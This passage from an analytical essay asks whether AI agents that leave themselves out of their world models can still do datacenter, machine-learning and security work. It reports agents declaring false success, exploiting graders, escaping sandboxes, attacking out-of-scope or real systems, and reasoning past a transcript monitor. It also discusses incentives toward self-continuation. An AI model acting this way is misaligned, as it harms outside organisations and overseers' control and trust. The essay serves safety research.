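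Leaving the connection out also has a safety benefit, because a planner that knew its successors would run on a chip might favour a circuit that helped them in ways the scoring function did not measure. Google checks that a changed circuit still works correctly, which reduces this danger. Such checks matter more for counterintuitive designs, because people are less likely to notice a problem by reading them.

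AlphaEvolve's Gemini models were almost certainly trained on text about Gemini, TPUs and Google's datacenters, so AlphaEvolve is not a self-omitting planner. Its results are evidence that this work does not require self-knowledge, but they are not an example of a system doing the work without it.

Label omission should therefore have no drawback in offline design. Instance omission is also feasible but takes some care. For job scheduling, designers would remove the planner's own jobs and machines from the records. If the planner is a large language model, its jobs may take up a sizeable share of the machines, so designers should replace them with invented jobs of the same size instead of just deleting them. Kernels and chips are harder, because a planner may have to read the text of a component that it also uses. Designers can leave out the particular chips and the running copy of the planner,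 but not the design they share. They could present the component as a standalone problem, with no information about which systems use it.

Domain omission fails if the omitted domain is computing. Novikov and colleagues explain that writing a good tiling rule requires knowing the chip's memory, the sizes its multiplication unit handles best and details of the compiler. When they removed background information from AlphaEvolve's prompts in two mathematical tasks, its results got worse. A planner could probably do most of this work without a model of human behaviour, since people supply the goal at the start and judge the design at the end.

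### What AI agents do in live operation

Most AI agents in live operation investigate problems and leave the repairs to people. Of the 22 systems based on language models that Zhao and colleagues examined, 14 only advised a human operator, 6 could gather evidence but not change anything, and 2 could make changes within narrow limits.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for the causes of failures in Meta's recommendation and ranking systems and has helped with several thousand incidents. Among the investigations that Meta scored, it found the exact cause in 45% and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. The time from detecting a problem to bringing it under control was about 52% shorter in incidents where the agent assisted. This was not a controlled trial, so some of the difference may reflect which incidents the agent worked on. Engineers still decide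 what to do about each failure.

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude investigates failures in the system that builds and tests the company's software. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports a median of 14 minutes from the opening of an incident to Claude's first analysis. Claude usually proposes a fix as a code change, which an engineer reviews and installs. A separate Claude agent with more authority uses an engineer's permissions to switch new features on gradually, and scales them back if problems appear.

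Claude also does larger repair jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of 1,000. An API is an interface through which programs use a service. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. These repairs resemble offline design, because engineers can test a change to source code before it goes into use. Even if customers use this API to access Claude, Claude would not need to know that to fix a bug in it.

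In another case, closer to live operation, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours.

In capacity allocation, Anthropic's on-call agent occasionally tells engineers how to add computing power when demand surges. Google uses a scheduling formula to make live decisions across a far larger system, but AlphaEvolve finished searching for the formula before it went into service. When a fixed rule is good enough, designers can have an AI find the rule offline instead of making each decision live.

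Benchmarks give agents more freedom to make repairs, and the results depend heavily on the test conditions. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents repaired up to 78.5% of failures on SREGym, which presents one failure at a time. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic applications and required repairs to last and to stay within set limits. Its best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 64.3% of attempts.

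Tian and colleagues created about sixty failures in an hour, with around six active at any time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never completed a repair before the benchmark removed the fault. At least some of these runs used Kimi K2.5, which is well behind today's leading models, so the score may understate what current agents can do. *InfraBench* (2026) found a related weakness across 18 configurations: agents often got a system working again but left later obligations unresolved.

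Few of these failures seem to come from a lack of self-knowledge. Of the 1,948 failed attempts in Incident-Arena, 756 involved an agent that declared success while the service was still unhealthy, and 448 involved a change the task did not permit. In 317 others, the agent ran out of time or steps. Knowing about a deadline might have helped in those cases, but designers can add a deadline to the world model without modeling its cause, as in the reservoir example.

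### When an agent needs to know what it runs on

Agents sometimes make the same mistake as a planner that restarts the server it runs on. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes two trials in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ended its own session. The agent tried to stop a script by killing every process whose command line contained the script's name. This included the agent's own process, because its command line contained its instructions, which mentioned the script.

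An agent that took its own process into account could have avoided this. A container, an isolated environment that can hide outside processes from the programs within it, could also have prevented it. If the agent had run outside the container and had been able to send commands only into it, the kill command could not have reached the agent.

Benchmark designers already do something similar. Fu and colleagues put the agent in its own container, limit which parts of the system it can change and hide the grading program. Tian and colleagues remove the benchmark's own activity from the data the agent sees. These methods would help maintain instance omission, though neither group was trying to build a self-omitting planner. But the barriers have to be sound. In an early version of Incident-Arena, an agent exploited a flaw to run code on the grading machine.

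A container holds only the program that issues the agent's commands. The language model usually runs in its developer's datacenter, so a self-omitting planner would have to leave out both the program and the model.

Anthropic's own service is a harder case, because Claude helps investigate failures in the system that runs Claude. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, the reliability engineer Alex Palcuie describes a rise in errors from Claude Opus 4.5 on New Year's Eve. Claude traced the errors to requests with exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending such requests, then found roughly 4,000 accounts created together and concluded that this was fraud. The investigation required knowledge of the service and its customers, but it did not matter that the service ran Claude.

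When Palcuie gave the talk in March 2026, the answer to its title question was still no. One of Claude's repeated mistakes was to misdiagnose the loss of the cache, which stores work already done on a prompt. If the service loses its cache, it has to process many prompts again, and the number of requests rises along with the errors. Claude would conclude that demand had increased and that Anthropic needed more servers. It did not understand how such caches fail, and it would need the same knowledge to investigate a competitor's service.

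An agent's dependence on the service matters when its own actions could cut off its access. Suppose it runs on one group of machines, and the right response to a fault is to move all traffic away from that group. If the agent moves the traffic step by step, it may lose its connection halfway through. It could instead send a single instruction to a separate program that completes the move. In Kubernetes, for example, which is widely used software for managing services, an operator specifies the desired arrangement, and programs called controllers keep making changes until the system matches it. The agent then doesn't need to know where it runs, because the move continues even if it loses its connection.

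The agent cannot use any of its knowledge during a complete outage. Palcuie's job includes fixing Claude without Claude's help when the service goes down. Self-knowledge could help an agent prepare for such an outage, but engineers can make those preparations themselves.

The agent's own activity can also cause a failure. Ghosh and colleagues warn that agents can overload monitoring services built for queries at human speed. Under label omission, an agent could notice that one account was sending thousands of queries and recommend limiting it, without knowing that the account was its own. Under instance omission, those queries would be missing from its data, so it might blame something else for the slowdown. External limits on the agent, like those Diviner uses, make the problem much less likely.

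Allocating scarce capacity is harder. Suppose a fault leaves 60 of 100 units of computing power, and the agent uses 5 of them. Whether customers should get those 5 depends on how useful the agent's further work would be. An agent that made this decision would have to weigh the value of keeping itself running, which is the reasoning designers want to exclude. Designers could instead reserve 5 units for the agent and show it a system with only 55. At worst, customers would lose about 8% of the remaining capacity while the agent did nothing useful.

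Live operation also keeps producing new information about the agent and its overseers. Anthropic's on-call agent adds a lesson to a log after each incident and reads the log before the next investigation. One entry describes how the engineer who built the agent mistakenly relied on a configuration file before checking the measurements. Such entries can improve later investigations, but they give the agent information about one of its overseers. Other entries could reveal which machines the agent depends on, as the logs did in the ten-server example.

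For this reason, omitting labels is easy to keep up during live operation but offers little protection. The work also requires a detailed map of dependencies, which can reveal the same information as the labels.

Instance omission protects better, and designers can maintain it by running the planner on separate machines and continuing to remove traces of the planner from the records it reads. Staff contacts complicate this further, though a planner can send an alert to an address without modelling the person who reads it. Instance omission fails if developers want one planner to manage every machine, including the ones it runs on.

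Domain omission fails for computers here too, and a planner that maintains a service like Claude also needs to know some machine learning. It could handle many routine repairs without a model of human behaviour, but would probably have treated the New Year's Eve fraud as an ordinary software bug.

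## Machine learning engineering

Machine learning engineers train AI models and repair the software that trains and runs them. An AI agent that does this work has to understand systems like itself, whereas a datacenter planner can often treat an AI model like any other program that needs processors and memory.

### Repairing a training run

An agent might look after the training of a large language model. At each step, the model predicts a batch of text, and the training code adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the predictions. The loss measures how bad the predictions are, so it should fall slowly over time, and a sudden jump in it is called a loss spike.

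*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a recurring loss spike in the training of a model with 375 billion weights. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there. The project's engineers decide how far back to restart after a spike, but an AI agent could take over that decision.

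The agent starts by diagnosing the problem. A faulty accelerator (a chip used for training) would probably cause failures at irregular points, so five failures in the same place suggest another cause. The text in that batch may be disrupting training, or the state saved at step 199,500 may already have been unstable. Earlier research links spikes to large weight adjustments and to outdated averages in the optimizer, the code that calculates those adjustments. The agent needs to know how language models behave in training to weigh these explanations.

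Next, the agent edits the training code to record the size of each layer's outputs and to make smaller adjustments after a restart. The new code has to fit in memory. The K2-Horizon code stores each weight in 4 bytes, and its optimizer keeps two averages per weight, which normally take another 8 bytes. Together they need

375 billion × 12 bytes = 4,500 gigabytes.

Each accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so these numbers alone would fill 32 of them. An edit that kept one extra copy of every weight would add 1,500 gigabytes and might crash the run.

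The agent then chooses an experiment. It could go back 1,000 steps, which it thinks has a 40% chance of getting past the spike, or 3,500 steps, which it thinks has a 90% chance whether or not the shorter rollback has failed. The researcher has allowed it as much computing as 5,000 training steps use. Trying the shorter rollback first costs, on average,

1,000 + 0.6 × 3,500 = 3,100 steps,

and succeeds 94% of the time. Going straight to the longer rollback costs 3,500 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. The agent should therefore try the shorter one first, provided that the budget covers the worst case of 4,500 steps. If the budget were 4,400, it could not afford both and should choose the longer one.

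Finally, the agent reports to the researcher. In the real run, going back to step 196,000 got training past the problem, but spikes returned about 300 steps later, so reporting the problem as solved would have been wrong. The agent also has to know what the researcher wants. Later, the K2-Horizon run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times. An agent might take this for a bug and limit restarts, but the engineers had deliberately set no limit, because they use repeated failures at one step to identify a checkpoint that needs attention.

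Meta uses an agent for much of this job. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes the agent, which tests ideas for improving the models that rank advertisements. Before it starts, it estimates how much computing power the plan needs and confirms the plan with an engineer. It then launches training jobs and drops those that run out of memory or whose loss explodes. In its first production use, three engineers using it proposed improvements to eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model.

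The table lists what the agent in the example has to represent, and when each item would also be about the agent itself.

| Item | Why the job needs it | What it concerns | When it also concerns this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The edited code has to fit | AI hardware in general | The agent runs on the same accelerators |
| Training code | The agent has to edit it | The model in training | The same code trains or runs the agent |
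| How models behave | It explains the spike | AI systems in general | The agent is, or contains, a language model |
| Compute budget | It limits the experiments | This project | The agent's own computing comes out of it |
| Researcher's aims | They determine what counts as success | A person | The researcher can also stop or change the agent |

### Why machine learning has to stay in the model

Domain omission fails here because most entries in the table belong to the domain it would remove. A planner whose world model leaves out machine learning cannot represent an unstable optimizer, so it cannot plan a repair.

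A self-omitting planner could still do small pieces of the work. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately set the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight adjustments, far too high. A language model read the training logs and chose at every step whether to double the rate, halve it or leave it alone, and the run recovered. The language model knew about machine learning, but a planner could do the same job by treating the loss as a curve and the learning rate as an adjustable number. The K2-Horizon monitor uses an even simpler rule, triggering a restart when ten losses in a row exceed 0.97 and the largest exceeds 1.2. Such a rule can respond to a spike but cannot diagnose why repeated restarts have failed.

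Some repairs need much more specialised knowledge. Language models contain a step that rescales each layer's outputs, but in a model 8,192 numbers wide, a single output can still reach √8,192, or about 90. The K2-Horizon researchers lowered this limit in four of their smaller models by rescaling the outputs in groups. With groups of 128, for example, the limit is √128, or about 11. They report that this made training much more stable, although one of the four models still needed 43 rollbacks. An agent would have to understand how language models work internally to invent such a change or judge whether it had worked.

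Because a researcher can write down the deadline and the permitted changes for a repair like this, leaving out human behaviour is more practical here than when engineers want to know how people respond to a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), for example, describes the model searching records of test sessions for signs that users were pleased, annoyed or in need of clarification.

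### KernelEvolve

Work that needs detailed knowledge of AI hardware may need no self-knowledge at all. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that Meta built to write kernels, the small chip-specific programs that AlphaEvolve also improves. An engineer specifies an operation and a chip. Language models propose kernels, and the system tests each one and gives it the score

time taken by the standard version / time taken by the new kernel.

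A kernel scores 4 if it takes 3 milliseconds and the standard version takes 12, and it scores 0 if it gives wrong answers or fails to run. The system saves the candidate kernels in a search tree and uses test results to decide which to develop further.

Meta designs some of its own chips, and public training data contains little about them. Without help, language models write code for ordinary graphics chips, which fails or gives wrong results on Meta's. Meta's kernel-writing system therefore draws on a collection of documents about Meta, Nvidia and AMD chips, with 15 to 40 for each kind, and retrieves those relevant to each problem. It produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of 160 operations and three kinds of chip. In practical use, its kernels ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as the standard versions. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) also reports that the kernels let one advertising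 model handle over 60% more work on Nvidia chips and sped up the training of another by over 25% on Meta's own.

As with AlphaEvolve, the planner needs no information about what it runs on to do any of this. KernelEvolve can use Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5 or Meta's own Llama to write kernels, and it has sped up one of the Llama models, but a kernel's score does not depend on which model wrote it.

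The document collection makes omission look more feasible, because designers can supply detailed knowledge of one chip when a task needs it. But KernelEvolve can also search Meta's main code repository, which contains billions of lines. Designers of a self-omitting planner would have to restrict that search, or the planner could find its own code while looking for an example.

Anthropic uses a similar task to test each new Claude model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model, and has to make that code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is.

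### What agents do inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and one researcher can run several agents at once. Before June, total agent time was below total human time.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. That overstates the output, because the figure counts hours of running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea still adds a full workday to the figure.

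In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached this goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn says this system would choose its own research questions and need less supervision.

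OpenAI sorted the agents' work using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were doing more of every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of their output. Staff say that agents are particularly good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding its office hours for helping researchers.

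The median researcher now uses more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Agents succeeded more often between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

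OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary and doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with them. As agents take over some tasks, those hardest to automate delay the rest, and computing power may become a tighter limit. Computing power also grew during the period, so agents may not be the reason for the additional experiments. The usage figures miss some agent activity, and "researcher" includes managers and infrastructure staff. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. According to a comment about *Research acceleration* on the forum LessWrong, the sample was 2% of conversations from January to July.

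The account also reports that in July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service that hosted training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August, it placed further limits on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Computing for models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

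Most of the work that OpenAI describes requires knowledge of AI systems in general. OpenAI does not report how much of it involved the systems that run the agents themselves, a figure that would show how often instance omission hinders the work.

### Choosing the next research step

An automated researcher would also have to decide what to try next. Anthropic tested this on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

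Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researcher could have done better, so these rates don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. How often Claude would beat a researcher over a normal week depends on how common each kind of moment is. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of improvement in Claude's judgement, because both models faced the same moments.

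A planner seems to need little self-knowledge to decide what to check next in a crashing run. The session record is harder to reconcile with omission because it includes Claude's own earlier suggestions. Under label omission, designers could attribute these to an unnamed assistant. Under instance omission, they would have to remove the suggestions but keep the results, or the planner might propose something that had already failed.

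### When the agent works on itself

Instance omission is harder to maintain when an agent edits the code that runs it. Designers can take a server off a list, but every copy of a program has the same text, so an agent that edits an idle copy of its own program reads an accurate description of the program it is running on.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program while the language model inside it stays fixed. Each rewrite produces a new agent, which joins an archive of earlier ones. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Designers could present such a program to the agent as an ordinary coding job, then test and install the result themselves. The agent would still be working on its own code, even though the task didn't say so. Meta's ranking agent avoids this problem because it works only on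 the code for ranking advertisements, though Meta hopes it will eventually "continuously optimize its own performance-critical infrastructure".

A different difficulty arises when the agent's reasoning and its experiments share a computing budget. Suppose that the agent repairing the training run uses as much computing for its own reasoning as 600 training steps. That leaves 4,400 of the researcher's 5,000 steps for experiments. A planner that leaves out its own consumption still tries the shorter rollback first. If that fails, only 3,400 steps remain, and the longer rollback needs 3,500. The planner's chance of success is therefore 40%, compared with 90% if it had gone straight to the longer rollback.

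Designers can avoid this loss by subtracting the 600 in advance and giving the planner a budget of 4,400. Some existing systems similarly keep separate budgets. *RSI-Master* (2026) gives its research agents 12 hours on a fixed set of accelerators and a separate limit on calls to outside language models. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent could train models only by submitting jobs to a scheduler, and used about 2,400 accelerator-hours over ten weeks. But with a fixed allowance, the planner can't shift budget between its own reasoning and experiments, even when a little more reasoning would avoid a long run.

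Training a successor is the hardest case for instance omission, because a self-omitting planner is supposed to leave its successors out of its world model but cannot leave out a model it has to train. OpenAI called GPT‑5.3‑Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", because the team used early versions to debug the training run and adapt the software around the model. After release, the model helped adjust the number of machines serving it.

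*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) found that a model's idea of itself can affect how it treats a successor. Hao and Ho trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its family of models or its goal. The statements expressed no preferences or intentions, but when the trained models were given control over a successor, they tended to build it as their own continuation. This suggests that omitting the label has some value, at least for language models.

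Developers could also have one system train a model of a different design. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten leading models each had six days to turn the same base model into a useful assistant. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and that model's existing assistant version across 12 benchmarks. Since all ten worked on the same base model, a system did not need to have the same design as the model it trained.

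*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan et al., 2026) compared self-improvement with improvement by an outside model. A small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, could retrain itself and edit the software around it, and each accepted version carried out the next round. In other runs, more capable OpenAI models made the improvements to Qwen's system and stayed unchanged themselves. The outsiders did not consistently do better. When the goal was factual knowledge, the self-improving system raised its score from 82% to 88%, while the two outsiders reached 86.6% and 82%. But in the runs without benchmark feedback, the self-improving systems worked for 25 to 29 hours and the outsiders for 1 to 7, and the outsiders never changed the model's weights. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether self-knowledge helped.

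Even a planner that never works on its own code or its successor learns that language models run on accelerators, and that developers retrain them when they misbehave and replace them when better ones become available. If the planner is a language model, these facts apply to it, whether or not it infers that it is one.

Such knowledge can affect the planner's plans even if it doesn't make that inference, as the wiring diagram could in the pumping example. If the planner's goal is to finish a research project, and its world model includes the fact that agents of a certain design run the project's experiments, it has a reason to keep those agents from being replaced.

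## Cybersecurity

Security work differs from datacenter operations and machine learning engineering because many of the machines a security agent can reach belong to someone else. In defensive work, an agent looks for weaknesses in an organisation's systems, helps fix them and watches for intruders. In authorised testing, it attacks those systems to find out what a real attacker could do. In both, it must keep to the machines the owner has assigned to it.

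### What a security agent has to represent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a practice network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, and protective software runs on the machines. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

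OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the network's services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. An agent can't do this without a detailed model of the machines, their connections and each account's permissions, so its model again has to include computing.

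The agent also has to know where in the network its commands come from, because this determines what it can reach. AISI started both models further inside the network than it had intended. But the machine that sends the commands can be different from the one that does the planning. A self-omitting planner could represent the machine that sends the commands as its starting point, just as the reservoir planner represents its pumps, and leave out the machine that does the planning.

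Zero Energy had no real users and no security team to respond to an attack. On a real network, an agent would have to consider employees who choose weak passwords, administrators who approve changes and defenders who might mistake a test for a break-in. An agent guarding a network also has to anticipate attackers. Leaving out human behaviour would therefore do more damage in cybersecurity than in repairing a training run.

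### Why the boundary is a fact about the agent

Every authorised test has a *scope*, which sets out the systems the tester may touch and what it may do to them. Suppose a company uses a planner to test machines 1 to 12 on a network of 20, and a supplier that owns the other eight uses a different planner to test those. The supplier's planner may test machine 15 but the company's may not, although the machine's software, address and flaws are the same for both. Permission depends on the tester as well as the system and its owner, so the permitted targets can't be determined from a description of the network that leaves out the tester.

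Under label omission, the world model might include both contracts, but the planner still would not know which one applied to it. Yamin and colleagues' result about agents in several possible worlds implies that the planner could not do well under both contracts without knowing this.

The cost of getting this wrong can be very large. Suppose each machine has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the planner has time to attack all 20 and find every flaw. It scores one point for each flaw on a permitted machine and loses ten points for each forbidden machine it attacks. A planner that knows the boundary expects 6 points. A planner that treats every machine as permitted expects 10 and actually gets, on average,

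6 − (8 × 10) = −74.

The omission cost is 80 points. If the designers had left permission out of the score, the formula would give an omission cost of zero, because a planner that knew the boundary would also attack all 20 machines. To respect a boundary by choice, a planner therefore needs it in both its world model and its goal.

Designers can supply the boundary without giving the planner any information about itself. They can leave out the contracts and state that only machines 1 to 12 count, or remove the other eight from the model. This is like specifying that the pumps stop after day six in the reservoir planner's task without giving the reason.

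A list works as long as it covers everything the planner might find, but security testing often turns up things that nobody listed. For example, a password stored on machine 4 might open an account with an outside storage provider. The planner could treat everything unlisted as forbidden, which is safe but may miss a route that a real attacker would use. Otherwise it has to work out whether the company being tested had the right to let it use that account, which is again a question about the planner's own authority.

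Instance omission can also give an agent a reason to try to get out of its sandbox, the isolated environment to which testers usually confine it. If the planner's model contains no overseers, a blocked connection at the edge of the sandbox looks like one more defence that the exercise requires the agent to get past.

### Stating the boundary and enforcing it

Current agents represent their overseers but still sometimes cross boundaries that people have explained to them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports tests that AISI ran in a simulation before GPT-6 Astra's release. The model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6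 Astra occasionally attacked others.

The model often asked for permission first, which a planner that left out its overseers could not do. In reply, it received an automated instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Training can make such violations much rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* introduces a version of GPT-6 Astra that the company trained to stay within the scope researchers set. In a test without safety instructions, it went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. It never did so with those instructions. At the 0.07% rate, 10,000 runs would still produce about seven violations. The improvement came from training an agent to take account of its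 boundary, which is the opposite of omission.

A barrier outside the agent suits a self-omitting planner better, because it works regardless of what the planner knows. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran the Zero Energy tests "with the internet off". But the barrier has to hold, and in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox and looked for a benchmark's answers online. An agent that defends a live network also needs some access to real systems, so designers have to decide in advance which connections to leave open.

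OpenAI's defence of its own systems is harder to reconcile with omission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the company used GPT-6 Cyber to help secure the infrastructure that trains its models. In controlled tests, agents escaped from isolated environments and ran code on the host computers, and OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences. Designers could give a self-omitting planner a copy of such an environment and present it as an unrelated product. But a weakness the planner found there might also exist in its own barrier, so people would have to repair that barrier before the planner worked behind it again.

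### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It found three of them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

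Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated while it acted against outside organisations. An unreleased research model lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was in a sealed copy, and attacked systems near its target until it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 confused a fictional company with a real one with almost the same name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then entered an outside organisation's system.

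The models had plenty of evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information it had received during its incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. For the research model's long deliberation, the figures were 66% and 31%.

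Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcripts with changes, to see what would have stopped the models.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to a harmful plan | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It said they might be real in about 88% of replays instead of 11%, but still acted outside its sandbox in about 45%, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
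| Research model, after seeing a real company's name | None | It stopped within ten turns in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model, same point | Its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real | It always stopped |
| Research model, same point | Its reasoning began with a statement that the internet was simulated | It never stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | None | It acted on the real company's system in 69% of replays |
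| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

AI systems graded most of these replays, and many of the replays began after the model had already started to misbehave, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates.

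### A wrong model or a missing one

The incidents can be taken as a warning against self-omission, because the designers of a self-omitting planner deliberately keep some of its predictions false, and these models did harm while holding false beliefs about where they were. The clearest support comes from the research model's replays, in which a single sentence about whether the situation was real determined whether the model stopped. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test and ran each model in it 150 times. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and in every such run the model had stated that the environment was simulated. Since the models were right, it is harder to predict what they would do on a real network.

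But Claude had a detailed and mistaken model of its own situation. It reasoned about being in a test, who had built the test and what they had probably intended. Anthropic suspects that training in many simulated environments inclines its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A planner with no representation of itself could not conclude that it was being tested, so it could not use that conclusion to dismiss harm to other people. On this view, the incidents give some support to omission, because Claude used its knowledge of how developers test AI models to excuse the harm.

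This second interpretation fits Mythos 5 and the research model better. A self-omitting planner makes false predictions about its own hardware and overseers, but it can still correctly predict what an attack would do to a stranger's database. Whether that prediction would affect its choice of plan depends on its goal.

Opus 4.7 is closer to a case of missing knowledge. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, so it was mostly right about its target. But it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that it had none. Nobody had told it the scope of the exercise, and it assumed that any system it could reach with a matching name was in scope, as one would expect of a planner without a boundary. The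 missing boundary also explains why information about permission changed its behaviour when more information about the company did not.

Opus 4.7 may also have misread traces left by its own copies. Four runs attacked the same company, and Anthropic suspects that AI instances created some of the user accounts the model found there. The model thought the organisers had added one account for the exercise, and wondered whether that account was the answer it was looking for. A planner that doesn't account for its copies would be prone to this mistake, because it would have to attribute their traces to someone else.

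Some of the danger had little to do with the information the models had. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier and was still in its context. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Self-omission would not remove that tendency. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a separate AISI test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a hidden connection cannot explain that case.

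The incidents also show that outside enforcement should not rely on the agent's account of its environment. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses another AI model to review transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A network barrier does not depend on the agent's reasoning, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

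### Removing hacking from the training data

Developers might apply domain omission more narrowly by removing knowledge of cyberattacks and keeping the rest of computing. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Anyone can download the model's weights, and the company did not want the model to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

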